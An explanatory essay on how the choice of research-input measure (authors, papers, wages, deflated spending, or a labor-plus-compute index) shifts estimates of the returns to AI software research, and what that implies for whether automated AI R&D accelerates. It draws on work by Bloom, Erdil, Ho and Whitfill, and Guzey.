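# How the choice of input measure changes estimates of the returns to AI software research

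## What the returns to research measure, and why the input matters

The returns to research effort, written r, describe how much a technology improves when more research goes into it. Economists have estimated r for crop yields, medicine, computer hardware and whole economies. Here the technology is AI software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that determine how much computing power, or compute, a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If the compute needed falls to a third, software efficiency has tripled. An r of 2 means that a lasting 1 percent rise in research input eventually raises software efficiency by 2 percent.

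The usual estimate of the returns to research, r, divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input, with both rates in natural logarithms. Suppose efficiency triples in a year (ln 3, or about 1.10). If research input doubled in that year (ln 2, or about 0.69), r is 1.58. If input tripled, r is 1, and if it quadrupled, r is 0.79. Software progress is the same in all three cases, but r differs because the analyst has measured research input differently. The measure might be people, money, or people together with the chips on which they test their ideas.

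These numbers are plausible. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that efficiency triples each year. They also cite estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grows two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. Dividing the log growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives an r between 1 and 1.58, while dividing by that of chips gives 0.92. In their own rough calibration, research input also triples each year, so r is exactly 1.

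Whether r is above or below 1 matters because AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the resulting feedback loop, in which better AI does better AI research, could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use r to describe the balance between these two effects. After full automation, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and calculate that at these values, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

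### The Jones law of motion

The standard starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods, apply it to software. With A for software efficiency and R for research input, it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

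The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the technology advances. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same research effort can sustain. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and a team of constant size keeps efficiency growing at a constant rate forever, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model. Economists call β the fishing-out effect, a name Ord (2026) also uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

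The exponent λ describes how the speed of progress depends on the amount of research effort at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the speed. If λ is one half, doubling effort raises the speed by only 41 percent, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time on coordination, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

The returns to research are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. This ratio determines how much a lasting increase in research input eventually raises efficiency, A. Suppose a company raises its research input 1 percent above its previous path and keeps it there. At first, the growth rate of A rises by about λ percent. As A rises above its old path, the remaining ideas become harder to find, and the growth rate falls back. A eventually settles about λ/β percent above its old path, growing no faster than before. With β at 1 and efficiency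 tripling every year, half of this adjustment takes between seven and eight months.

An analyst who has only two smooth exponential curves, one for research input and one for efficiency, can estimate the ratio r but cannot tell how much of it comes from fishing out and how much from stepping on toes. The same steady growth in input goes with the same steady growth in efficiency whether λ and β are both 1 or both one half.

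### From the law to a ratio of growth rates

The derivation takes a few lines. Write g_A for the growth rate of A and g_R for the growth rate of R.

1. The law of motion is g_A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ.
2. Taking logarithms gives ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln R.
3. The rate of change of ln A over time is g_A, and that of ln R is g_R. So the rate of change of ln g_A is −β g_A + λ g_R.
4. On a balanced growth path, where A and R each grow at a constant rate, g_A does not change. The left side is then zero, and β g_A = λ g_R.
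5. Rearranging gives r = λ/β = g_A/g_R.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same ratio without assuming that the exponents are constant. They consider balanced growth a reasonable benchmark because algorithmic progress has been smooth and steady, but they do not expect growth to stay balanced during an AI-driven acceleration. When growth is not balanced, the ratio can be far off, as in Erdil and colleagues' data on the chess engine Stockfish, where it is off by a factor of almost three.

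Logarithmic rates make it easy to compare periods of different length. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The natural logarithm of 700 is 6.55, which over seven years is 0.94 a year, or annual efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold. The value of r is above 1 when efficiency grows faster than research input, which on this measure means that research input grew less than about 2.5-fold a year.

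The level of the research input does not affect the estimate of r. Multiplying R by a constant leaves g_R unchanged, and θ absorbs the difference. An analyst who counts only half of a company's researchers gets the same r as one who counts them all, as long as that fraction stays constant. Measuring the budget in euros instead of dollars also gives the same r if the exchange rate is constant. Two measures of research input give different values of r only when they grow at different rates, which they often do in a young field.

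Erdil and colleagues point to the choice between narrow and broad counts of research input. A narrow count, such as the staff of a few leading projects, tends to grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Suppose that in one year the leading projects grow from 100 researchers to 300, the wider field grows from 10,000 to 12,000, and efficiency triples. Then r is 1 on the narrow count and about 6 on the broad one. Which count is right depends on whose work produced the improvement.

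Omitting an input causes a different problem. Software researchers test their ideas on computers, and the compute they use has grown along with their number. Dividing efficiency growth by headcount growth alone credits the researchers with whatever the extra compute contributed. The result may accurately describe how much efficiency rose in the past for each percent of growth in staff, but it would be a poor guide to what happens if staff grow and compute does not.

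The difficulty of measuring research input predates work on AI. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors popularized the term "returns to research effort" in a 2020 study of research productivity. According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom's team wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases. They gave up because generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and they could not build a data series for the research behind them.

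### The threshold in the simplest case

Now let AI systems do all of the research, on a fixed stock of compute c. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research work. Research effort is then R = c × A, and the law of motion becomes:

g_A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If they are equal, growth stays exponential. If λ is smaller, each gain lowers the growth rate and progress slows, although it never stops. Since r is λ/β, growth accelerates only when r exceeds 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the threshold this way, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets up the same case, which the researcher Tom Davidson named the "software-only singularity".

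The opening example shows how much the choice of input matters. Suppose that λ is 1 and that efficiency is still tripling every year when AI systems take over. Under the law of motion, the growth rate g then changes at the rate (λ − β) × g², so after t years it is g₀/(1 − (λ − β) g₀ t), where g₀ is the starting rate of 1.10. The table shows these growth rates converted back into yearly multiples.

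| Past yearly growth of research input | r | Pace at takeover | Pace after one year | Pace after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 1.58 | 3-fold a year | 6.3-fold a year | about 330-fold a year |
| Tripled | 1.00 | 3-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
| Quadrupled | 0.79 | 3-fold a year | 2.3-fold a year | 2.0-fold a year |

In the top row, the formula reaches infinity after about two and a half years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this result, and treats such a point as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then. The comparison between the rows is useful because it shows that the same history of software progress can lead to either a runaway or a slowdown, depending on the assumptions about past input.

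This simple model leaves out experiment compute. It assumes that thinking alone produces better software, so more efficient AI researchers need nothing else to be more productive. Epoch AI itself cautions that experiments probably matter a great deal and that better software may not make them much cheaper. If so, the model overstates the chance of acceleration. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the condition for acceleration can then become much harder to meet, depending on how easily labor can replace compute.

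The threshold also assumes that research effort rises one for one with A. That is plausible if A measures how little compute a given AI system needs to run. Many estimates of r instead use training efficiency, or the amount of data a system needs to learn a task, and Epoch AI notes that a threshold of 1 is much less meaningful for those estimates. The threshold also changes with the feedback loop. Erdil and colleagues give the example of a whole economy in which the research input is capital, built from the economy's own output. Growth explodes when r + α exceeds 1, where α is the exponent on capital in production. If α is one third, an r of just over 0.67 is enough.

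The same condition appears in several notations in the sources. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, the power to which A is raised once AI does the research. With λ at 1 and β at one half, Ord's r is 1.5 and Bloom's is 2. The two quantities pass 1 together but generally differ otherwise. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* writes φ for 1 − β and states the condition as λ + φ > 1, which is equivalent to λ > β.

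### What can count as research input

Five candidates recur in the estimates.

- Headcount is the number of people who do the research, with each person counting the same.
- Wage-weighted labor counts the same people in proportion to their pay, on the assumption that pay tracks skill.
- Raw spending is the money that goes into research in a year, whatever it buys and at whatever prices.
- Deflated spending is raw spending divided by a price index (a deflator), so that it tracks the quantity of research inputs and not their cost.
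- A labor-plus-compute index averages the growth rates of human research labor and of the compute that research uses, each weighted by its share of research spending.

Deflating research spending changes the estimate of r substantially when input prices move quickly. If spending triples in a year and the price of research inputs rises by 20 percent, the quantity of inputs has grown 2.5-fold, and a tripling of efficiency implies an r of 1.20. If the price falls by 20 percent instead, the quantity has grown 3.75-fold and r is 0.83. Bloom and his co-authors divided spending by researchers' wages, which makes sense where salaries make up most of the budget. For AI companies, Cunningham and colleagues find that no ready-made deflator fits, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages do not.

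The index uses quantities, so it needs no deflator, but it does need spending shares. It weights inputs by spending because a company that minimizes its costs buys more of each input until the last dollar spent on each brings the same gain. An input's share of the budget then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company has 1 percent more of that input. Suppose that in one year labor doubles, experiment compute quadruples and efficiency triples. If compute accounts for a third of spending, the log of the index rises by 0.92 and r is 1.19. If compute accounts for two thirds, the log of the index rises by 1.16 and r is 0.95.

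AI companies publish little about these shares. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of the companies' research budgets goes to running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report the split between people, experiments and AI labor, because better estimates of r depend on this information.

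## Estimates from counts of authors and papers

AI companies reveal little about their research budgets, but papers list their authors, and databases of papers go back decades. Erdil and colleagues used counts of authors to estimate r for four kinds of software. The takeoff model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* draws heavily on these estimates, and so does Forethought's argument that AI research could become self-reinforcing.

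### Four software fields

The first two fields are computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The third is SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The fourth is linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under linear constraints.

For each field, Erdil and colleagues measured output with a single number from earlier studies, the average rate at which software efficiency rose over a period of years. For input, they used OpenAlex, a database that labels scholarly papers by topic, to count the different authors who had published on the subject. Papers on computer vision had to carry both the "deep learning" and "computer vision" labels, while papers in the other fields needed only one label.

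The table shows their results. The figures for author growth are their efficiency growth rates divided by their simple ratios of efficiency growth to author growth.

| Field and period | What fell as efficiency rose | Efficiency doubled every | Author growth per year | Simple ratio | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training compute | 9 months | 89% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
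| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Training data | 11 months | 58% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Running time | 2 years | 9% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Running time | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The median is above 1 in all four fields. More than three quarters of the probability lies above 1 for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but only a little more than half does for linear programming. Epoch AI describes none of the four results as statistically significant, although the 90 percent interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. Epoch AI puts more weight on the team's estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are much better.

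SAT solvers have the highest r of the four because their author count grew slowly. Computer vision software improved almost three times as fast as SAT software, in logarithms, but its author count grew almost eight times as fast. Because r is the rate of improvement divided by the growth rate of the author count, vision's r is less than half that of SAT solvers.

The output figure for SAT solvers is also rough. It comes from a statement in an earlier paper that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the classic two-year doubling time for hardware. Progress has been much faster than that on some kinds of SAT problem and much slower on others.

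### Updating on one data point

One growth rate cannot determine the three parameters of the law of motion (λ, β and θ), let alone a fourth for random noise. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of possible values, called the prior, and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

1. They gave λ and β each a prior with a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.08 to 12.7. Since r is λ/β, its prior also has a median of 1, and its 90 percent range runs from 0.027 to 37.5.
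2. They added random noise to the law of motion, so that each combination of parameters produces a spread of possible histories.
3. They put the author counts into the law of motion and calculated how probable each combination made the one observed rise in efficiency.
4. They weighted the combinations by this probability. The weighted values of r give the medians and intervals in the table.

Computer vision shows how a single observation can rule out a wide range of values for r. The number of authors rose almost 600-fold in ten years. On a balanced growth path, efficiency would have slightly less than doubled in that time if r were 0.1, and would have risen by a factor with 28 digits if r were 10. It actually rose about 10,000-fold, which corresponds to an r of 1.45. Somewhat higher or lower values remain possible because the data are noisy and the field may have started out progressing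 faster or slower than its balanced pace.

The starting pace matters less when the record covers more progress. Vision efficiency doubled about 13 times, and the top of its interval for r is three times the bottom. That ratio is five for SAT solvers (between 10 and 11 doublings), eight for reinforcement learning (between four and five), and 13 for linear programming (just over three), compared with about 1,400 for the prior.

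The same observation provides much less information about λ and β separately. For computer vision, the 90 percent interval for β runs from 0.22 to 4.05 and that for λ from 0.29 to 6.02. The median for λ is above 1 in all four fields, which would mean doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic but hope the ratio of the two exponents is still reasonably accurate.

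The prior also somewhat affects the results. Erdil and colleagues chose one in which the number of authors and efficiency both typically grow at steady exponential rates. With only one observation, unusually slow progress then tends to shift the estimate toward stronger diminishing returns, and so toward a low r. This may be why the median for linear programming is 1.08, while the simple ratio is 1.51.

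A larger problem is that the intervals are calculated as if the author counts were correct. If the real research input grew twice as fast as the number of authors, r would be about half as large, and the intervals don't account for this. Erdil and colleagues warn that their results are sensitive to the choice of input measure and that they had too little data to compare measures. They write that even if the choice was poor, the exercise still demonstrates the method.

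Even with the right authors identified, an analyst can count either each year's research or all research to date. Davidson defines the returns as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If λ is 1, this definition gives the same result as the simple ratio over a long record, because A^β then rises in line with all the research done so far. Over a short record, the analyst has to include the work done before the first year. In linear programming, a cumulative count that started from zero in 1998 would rise about 44-fold between the end of its first year and the end of its twentieth, giving an r of about 0.55, compared with a simple ratio of 1.51.

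### Language models and counts of papers

Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Instead of authors, they counted papers that OpenAlex labels as both natural language processing and deep learning. For output, they used estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third of its previous level each year.

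Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models is above 1, and higher than their estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. They report that the 90 percent interval for language models is also above 1. But the intervals for the three fields are wide and overlap, and they describe their range of estimates as straddling 1. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite come from this work. All of these estimates assume a constant rate of software progress, and Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for that weak. They suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped progress up.

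They chose papers because some researchers are more productive than others and publish more. The choice changes r only if the number of papers per author changes over time. Suppose the average author in reinforcement learning published 5 percent more papers each year. The paper count would then grow by 66 percent a year instead of 58, and the simple ratio would fall from 1.66 to 1.50. The lower ratio is a better estimate if authors got more done, but not if they divided the same results among more papers.

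Papers are an awkward measure of research input because they are also a product of research, and economists have used them to measure output. *Measuring Science*, a study of academic research, estimated that 1 percent more research spending at an institution goes with only about 0.5 percent more papers. If the same held for AI over time, papers would grow half as fast as spending, and an estimate of r based on paper counts would be twice as high as one based on spending. The study also found that one data set implied sharply diminishing returns to academic research, but that these disappeared with a newer data set that covered an expanding range of papers.

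Much of the work on language models never appears in a paper. Ho and Whitfill point out that many people in AI research spend their time training models, which a paper count does not measure directly. If this unpublished work has grown faster than the number of papers, the estimate of r is too high. For this reason, they built a second measure from OpenAI's staff and compute.

### Compute and the productivity of researchers

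Leaving an input out of the count biases the estimate of r upward if that input grew faster than the count, and downward if it grew more slowly.

Experiment compute has probably grown faster than the number of authors in most of these fields, which makes r too high. The labor-plus-compute index corrects for this. With g_L for the growth rate of labor, g_X for that of experiment compute and s_X for the share of compute in research spending, it gives:

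r = g_A / ((1 − s_X) × g_L + s_X × g_X)

The correction can be large in a field where the number of people grows slowly. If SAT researchers' computing power doubled every two years, in line with the hardware trend, and compute made up half of their research costs, then research input grew by about 24 percent a year instead of 9, and the simple ratio falls from 4.17 to 1.61. If compute made up a quarter of costs, the ratio falls to 2.33.

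In computer vision, the number of authors grew by 89 percent a year, so compute had to grow faster than that to lower r. If compute quadrupled every year and made up half of costs, r would be 0.91, below the critical value. If compute only doubled every two years, r would rise to 1.88. Nobody has measured compute's share of costs in the four fields, so these figures show only how far the results could move.

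Ho and Whitfill note that better AI also depends on training data, which the model does not include as an input. If developers' efforts to collect and improve data have grown faster than the number of papers, leaving data out also makes the estimate of r too high.

Differences in researchers' productivity can bias the estimate in the other direction. A count of authors treats a student with one paper the same as the head of a large research group. This matters only if the mix of people changes, but in a fast-growing field it usually does. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the next person to enter research may be less productive than the average researcher. If so, research effort grows more slowly than the count, and the estimate of r is too low. In computer vision, a 10 percent yearly fall in the average author's productivity would raise the simple ratio from 1.45 to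 1.74. If growing fields attract more productive researchers instead, the estimate is too high.

### Ideas from other fields

Research in one field often benefits another. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output and so makes neural networks with many layers easier to train. Work in computer vision heavily inspired these connections, and the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses them. A count of language papers leaves out the vision research.

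The effect on r again depends on relative growth. Suppose that every year language research doubles and the efficiency of language models triples, which gives an r of 1.58. Now suppose that half of the research effort behind this progress took place in another field. The true r is 2.51 if that field grew by 20 percent a year, and 1.23 if it tripled every year.

Correcting for this is difficult. Ho and Whitfill considered adding papers from computer vision and other parts of AI to their count, but many of those papers are unrelated to language models. Adding them all would give irrelevant papers the same weight as the one that introduced the residual connection.

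Any broader count would probably grow more slowly and so give a higher r. The logarithmic growth rate of a narrow field's count equals that of the broader field's count plus that of the narrow field's share of it. In a new field, this share starts tiny and rises as people move in from neighboring subjects. A vision researcher who switches to deep learning adds one to the count of deep-learning authors but none to the count of all vision authors.

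The choice of labels could greatly change the estimate for computer vision. Deep learning was a small part of the field in 2012, so the number of authors labeled with both computer vision and deep learning had a lot of room to grow. If the number of all vision authors had grown by 20 percent a year, the same software progress would give an r of about 5 instead of 1.45. The difference shrinks as a field matures, because deep learning's share of authors eventually levels off. Both counts then grow at the same rate and give the same r.

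OpenAI's work often builds on academic research, so counting only companies also leaves out part of the effort behind their progress. Ho and Whitfill think that researchers and compute have both probably grown more slowly in academia than at AI companies, where staff numbers almost double each year. Companies own a growing share of the large clusters of AI chips, and the academic share of notable AI models has fallen. Including academia would slow the measured growth of research input and raise r. Ho and Whitfill could not make this correction because they lacked data on how much compute academic researchers have used over time.

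### Work untested at frontier scale

Ho and Whitfill also give a reason to leave academia out. Ideas from outside the major AI companies may be much less useful, because it is unclear whether they work at the scale of the largest models. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for one trained with thousands of times more compute, and few universities can afford the compute to test this. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson presented a related finding from his team at the University of Chicago's XLab. Roughly, the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

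If outside work contributes little, the narrow count is more accurate, and so is the lower r. But a company may depend on ideas published by outside researchers even if it needs enormous amounts of compute to confirm that they work at scale. Outside research would then deserve less weight than a count of its papers would give it, but more than zero.

This argument for counting only company researchers also makes it harder to justify using the number of researchers as the only input. If the most valuable improvements require large experiments, the compute for those experiments is a research input too.

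## Estimates from wages and research spending

One way to count researchers and their experiments together is to add up what both cost. Spending also gives more weight to better-paid people, which is an advantage over a headcount if they get more done. But a company's research budget can rise just because it pays the same people more, so analysts usually deflate it.

### Effective researchers in the US economy

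The best-known estimates based on spending come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, a 2017 working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. They divide research spending by the average yearly earnings of men with at least four years of college, and call the result the effective number of researchers. The OECD describes it as the number of scientists the money could employ if it were all spent on hiring them. It differs from a headcount because part of the money pays for equipment and materials.

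For the US economy as a whole, their spending figure is investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. Divided by the wage, this investment rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 percent a year. Their measure of output is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that labor and capital do not account for. TFP grew by about 1.5 percent a year, so the simple ratio gives an r of about 0.35.

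That ratio assumes balanced growth, but TFP growth fell by almost half over the period. Bloom and his co-authors allow for the slowdown and, with λ set to 1, estimate β at 3.4, which gives an r of 0.29. The commonly quoted figure of about 0.32 lies between the two estimates. At that value, a lasting doubling of research effort would eventually raise TFP by about a quarter.

Dividing research spending by wages corrects for rising pay when testing growth models like Romer's, in which ideas never get harder to find. Wages in such a model rise along with productivity, so the same research staff costs more every year. Without the correction, spending would rise with no increase in research effort, and research would wrongly appear to be getting less productive.

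Bloom and colleagues repeated all their calculations with GDP per person in place of graduate earnings and found similar results. They ran this check because far more people now go to college. If the average graduate is less able than in the past, average graduate earnings understate how much pay has risen for an equally able person. Dividing research spending by those earnings then overstates the growth in research effort, which makes the estimate of r too low.

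As another check, the paper sets λ to 3/4 to allow for duplicated work. Estimated research productivity in the US economy then falls by 4.1 percent a year instead of 5.3. But r, the ratio of λ to β, stays at about 0.29 because β also falls, from 3.4 to about 2.6. The check supports the paper's claim that research productivity is falling, but it doesn't test whether the paper uses the right input measure.

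### Deciding which research to count

Bloom and his co-authors' study of Moore's law shows how much the choice of input can matter. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a logarithmic growth rate of 35 percent a year. They collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. These firms also do research unrelated to packing more transistors onto a chip, so they tried several ways of separating out the relevant part. In the table, r is 35 percent divided by the yearly growth of effective research.

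| Research counted | Rise in effective research, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The narrow count multiplies each firm's research budget by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors. The broad count includes all research spending by specialized chip firms and uses patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. The half-weight rows also halve the contribution of newer firms that make memory chips or chips for cars and televisions.

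All six values are far above 1, but the highest is almost three times the lowest. Intel's research grew so quickly because the company accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Intel also drew on decades of work at other firms, so its own budget is a poor measure of the effort behind Moore's law. Most estimates of r for AI software are much closer to 1 than these, so a threefold difference due to the choice of input would determine whether they imply that progress accelerates.

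For medicine, Bloom and his co-authors used publications as the input, and the estimate also depends on which publications are counted. Between 1975 and 2006, the number of publications on cancer rose 3.5-fold, while the number reporting on clinical trials rose 14-fold. The years of life saved per publication fell by a factor of 1.2 if all cancer publications are counted, and by a factor of 4.8 if only those reporting on clinical trials are.

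Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that even the narrow count includes too much. They show how a few more adjustments could reverse the result for Moore's law:

1. The narrow count puts the rise in effective research at 8-fold.
2. Semiconductors now have many other uses, such as sensors and solar cells. If these take up half of the remaining research, the rise is 4-fold.
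3. The most talented engineers may have left for software. If the average chip researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, effective research has not grown at all.
4. If older and more bureaucratic firms also make it twice as hard to turn ideas into products, effective research has halved.

Guzey and his co-authors present the last three steps as a hypothetical exercise, and think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. But the exercise shows how unstable r becomes when measured input grows slowly. r is 7.3 after the first step and about 11 after the second. After the third, the growth rate of research input is zero, so r has no finite value.

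Bloom and his co-authors replied in September 2021, asking whether anyone really believes that the effective number of constant-quality researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. This is a good defense of their main claim that research effort rose while progress did not speed up. It is less useful for estimating r, which depends on how much effort rose.

Part of an AI company's research budget may also pay for work that does not improve software efficiency. If that part is a growing share of the budget, measured input grows faster than relevant input, and the estimate of r is too low. Semiconductors made up 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8 percent in 2010. If Intel's research spending shifted in the same way, its spending on semiconductor research grew 5.6 percentage points a year more slowly than its total research spending.

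Guzey and colleagues also object to how Bloom's team counts ideas. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose 64,197-fold, because chips gained transistors 1,155,546 times faster in 2014 than in 1971, while research rose 18-fold. The choice of definition doesn't affect r, which compares growth in transistor numbers with growth in research. Transistor numbers grew roughly exponentially, so they also rose about 1,155,546-fold. Dividing the logarithm of that rise (13.96) by the logarithm of the rise in research (2.89) gives an r of 4.8.

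Their objection to TFP as a measure of innovation is more serious for the US estimate. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold. If TFP misses a growing part of technological progress, the true r for the US economy is above 0.3. That r still describes how research raises the productivity of a whole economy, so it is weak evidence about whether r for AI software is above 1.

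### Two meanings of wage-weighted labor

Analysts use the term "wage-weighted labor" for two calculations. One divides the total wage bill by a single wage, such as the average earnings of graduates. The other averages the headcount growth rates of different skill groups, weighting each group by its share of total pay.

The two measures differ when researchers' pay rises faster than the common wage. Dividing the wage bill by the common wage counts all of this extra pay growth as additional research labor. The index of skill groups counts it only if the staff has shifted toward better-paid groups. If everyone gets the same raise and the mix of staff doesn't change, the index grows at the same rate as the headcount.

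Suppose that headcount grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.85 a year, or about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency at 1.1. Suppose also that the common wage stays constant while average pay rises by 20 percent a year (0.18 in logarithms), a figure that is assumed rather than estimated.

- If pay rises because staff are getting better, research labor grows by 0.85 plus 0.18, or 1.03, and r is about 1.07.
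- If pay rises because researchers are scarcer, research labor grows by 0.85 and r is 1.29.

Both values are above 1. In the simple model where AI systems do all of the research, λ is 1 and no experiments are needed, the growth rate of efficiency doubles after about seven years with the first value and after two years with the second.

Dividing the wage bill by the common wage gives an r of 1.07 in both cases, which is correct if staff have improved but too low if they are merely scarce. Dividing it by the researchers' own average pay removes the whole 20 percent and leaves the headcount, so r is 1.29 in both cases.

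The index of skill groups can be used to distinguish an improvement in staff from a general pay rise if the improvement comes from a change in the mix of staff. Suppose a company has 80 engineers who each earn $250,000 and 20 senior scientists who each earn $1 million. A year later it has 163 engineers and 71 senior scientists, with salaries unchanged. Headcount has risen 2.3-fold and average pay by about 20 percent. In log terms, the number of engineers has grown by 0.71 and the number of senior scientists by 1.27. The index weights these growth rates by each group's share of total pay, averaged over the start and end of the year, which is 43 percent for engineers and 57 percent for senior scientists. The index therefore grows by 1.03, and r is 1.07. If the company had reached the same headcount with its original mix and given everyone a 20 percent raise, the index would have grown by 0.85,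 and r would be 1.29.

The index fails when the average skill within a group rises. If the company replaces its engineers with better ones who have the same job title and cost 20 percent more, the index counts the higher pay as a price increase. An analyst could check for this by following the pay of the same people from year to year. A large raise for someone whose work has barely changed suggests that such workers have become scarcer.

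### When pay does not track ability

Both calculations assume that a researcher who is twice as productive earns twice as much. Bloom and his co-authors rely on this assumption when they argue that measuring research input by spending already corrects for a decline in talent. If a growing field has to hire less able people, they will earn less, and spending will rise more slowly than headcount.

Guzey and his co-authors reply that researchers' productivity varies enormously while their pay does not. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for men with a four-year degree. In 1956, William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, was the best-paid researcher at his own laboratory and earned only five times as much as the worst-paid one.

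They imagine an industry in which ten geniuses have all the ideas. Google hires the ten away, and the industry replaces them with 1,000 ordinary researchers, each paid a fifth as much. Spending on researchers rises 20-fold. If the newcomers together have as many ideas as the ten did, Bloom's method would conclude that the same progress now takes 20 times as much research.

A few famous engineers are weak evidence about a whole industry, and Guzey's team has no solid data on how the talent of chip researchers changed between 1971 and 2014. Besides, a change in average ability biases r only if pay does not change in proportion.

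Wage-based estimates of r can be much too low when average pay falls less than average productivity. Suppose a field quadruples its headcount while the productivity of the average researcher halves, so that effective labor doubles. If efficiency triples over the same period, r is 1.58. But if average pay falls by only 20 percent relative to the common wage, the wage bill divided by that wage rises 3.2-fold, and the estimate of r is only 0.94.

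For AI, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Guzey's team argues that software companies have drawn talent away from chipmakers, and cites starting salaries for software engineers of $187,000 at Google and $102,000 at Intel. If AI companies are now attracting better people, and pay rises by less than their productivity, then spending understates the growth of research labor and the estimate of r is too high.

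Erdil and colleagues point out that dividing by wages may also fail to address Ekerdt and Wu's (2023) concern that new researchers are less productive than average. If newcomers earn as much as everyone else, the wage bill divided by the wage equals the headcount. Suppose, for illustration, that each 1 percent increase in headcount adds only 0.7 percent to effective labor. In the example with headcount growth of 0.85, effective labor then grows by 0.60, and r is 1.85 instead of 1.29.

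If newcomers' pay reflected their lower productivity, spending would rise by 0.7 percent for each 1 percent increase in staff, and the correction Bloom and his co-authors describe would work. So this criticism, like Guzey's, depends on how closely pay follows productivity.

### Splitting spending into price and quantity

When a company buys only one research input, its spending E is the price P times the quantity Q. Taking logarithms and then the rate of change over time gives:

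growth of E = growth of P + growth of Q

With two inputs, labor and compute, growth of Q is the labor-plus-compute index. Growth of P is the deflator that a spending series needs, and it averages the two price changes with the same weights, where s_X is again the compute share of spending:

growth of P = (1 − s_X) × growth of pay + s_X × growth of the compute price

An analyst with good data on prices, quantities and shares would get the same r either way. Pay here means the price of researchers of constant ability, so the analyst still has to decide how much of any raise reflects better staff.

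For AI research, the deflator depends heavily on compute's share of spending, because pay rises while compute gets cheaper. Suppose spending and efficiency both triple in a year, and assume that pay for equally able researchers rises by 20 percent while the price of compute falls by 30 percent. The table shows what different compute shares would imply.

| Compute share of spending | Change in the deflator | Rise in research input | r |
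|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +20% | 2.5-fold | 1.20 |
| 20% | +8% | 2.8-fold | 1.07 |
| 50% | −8% | 3.3-fold | 0.93 |
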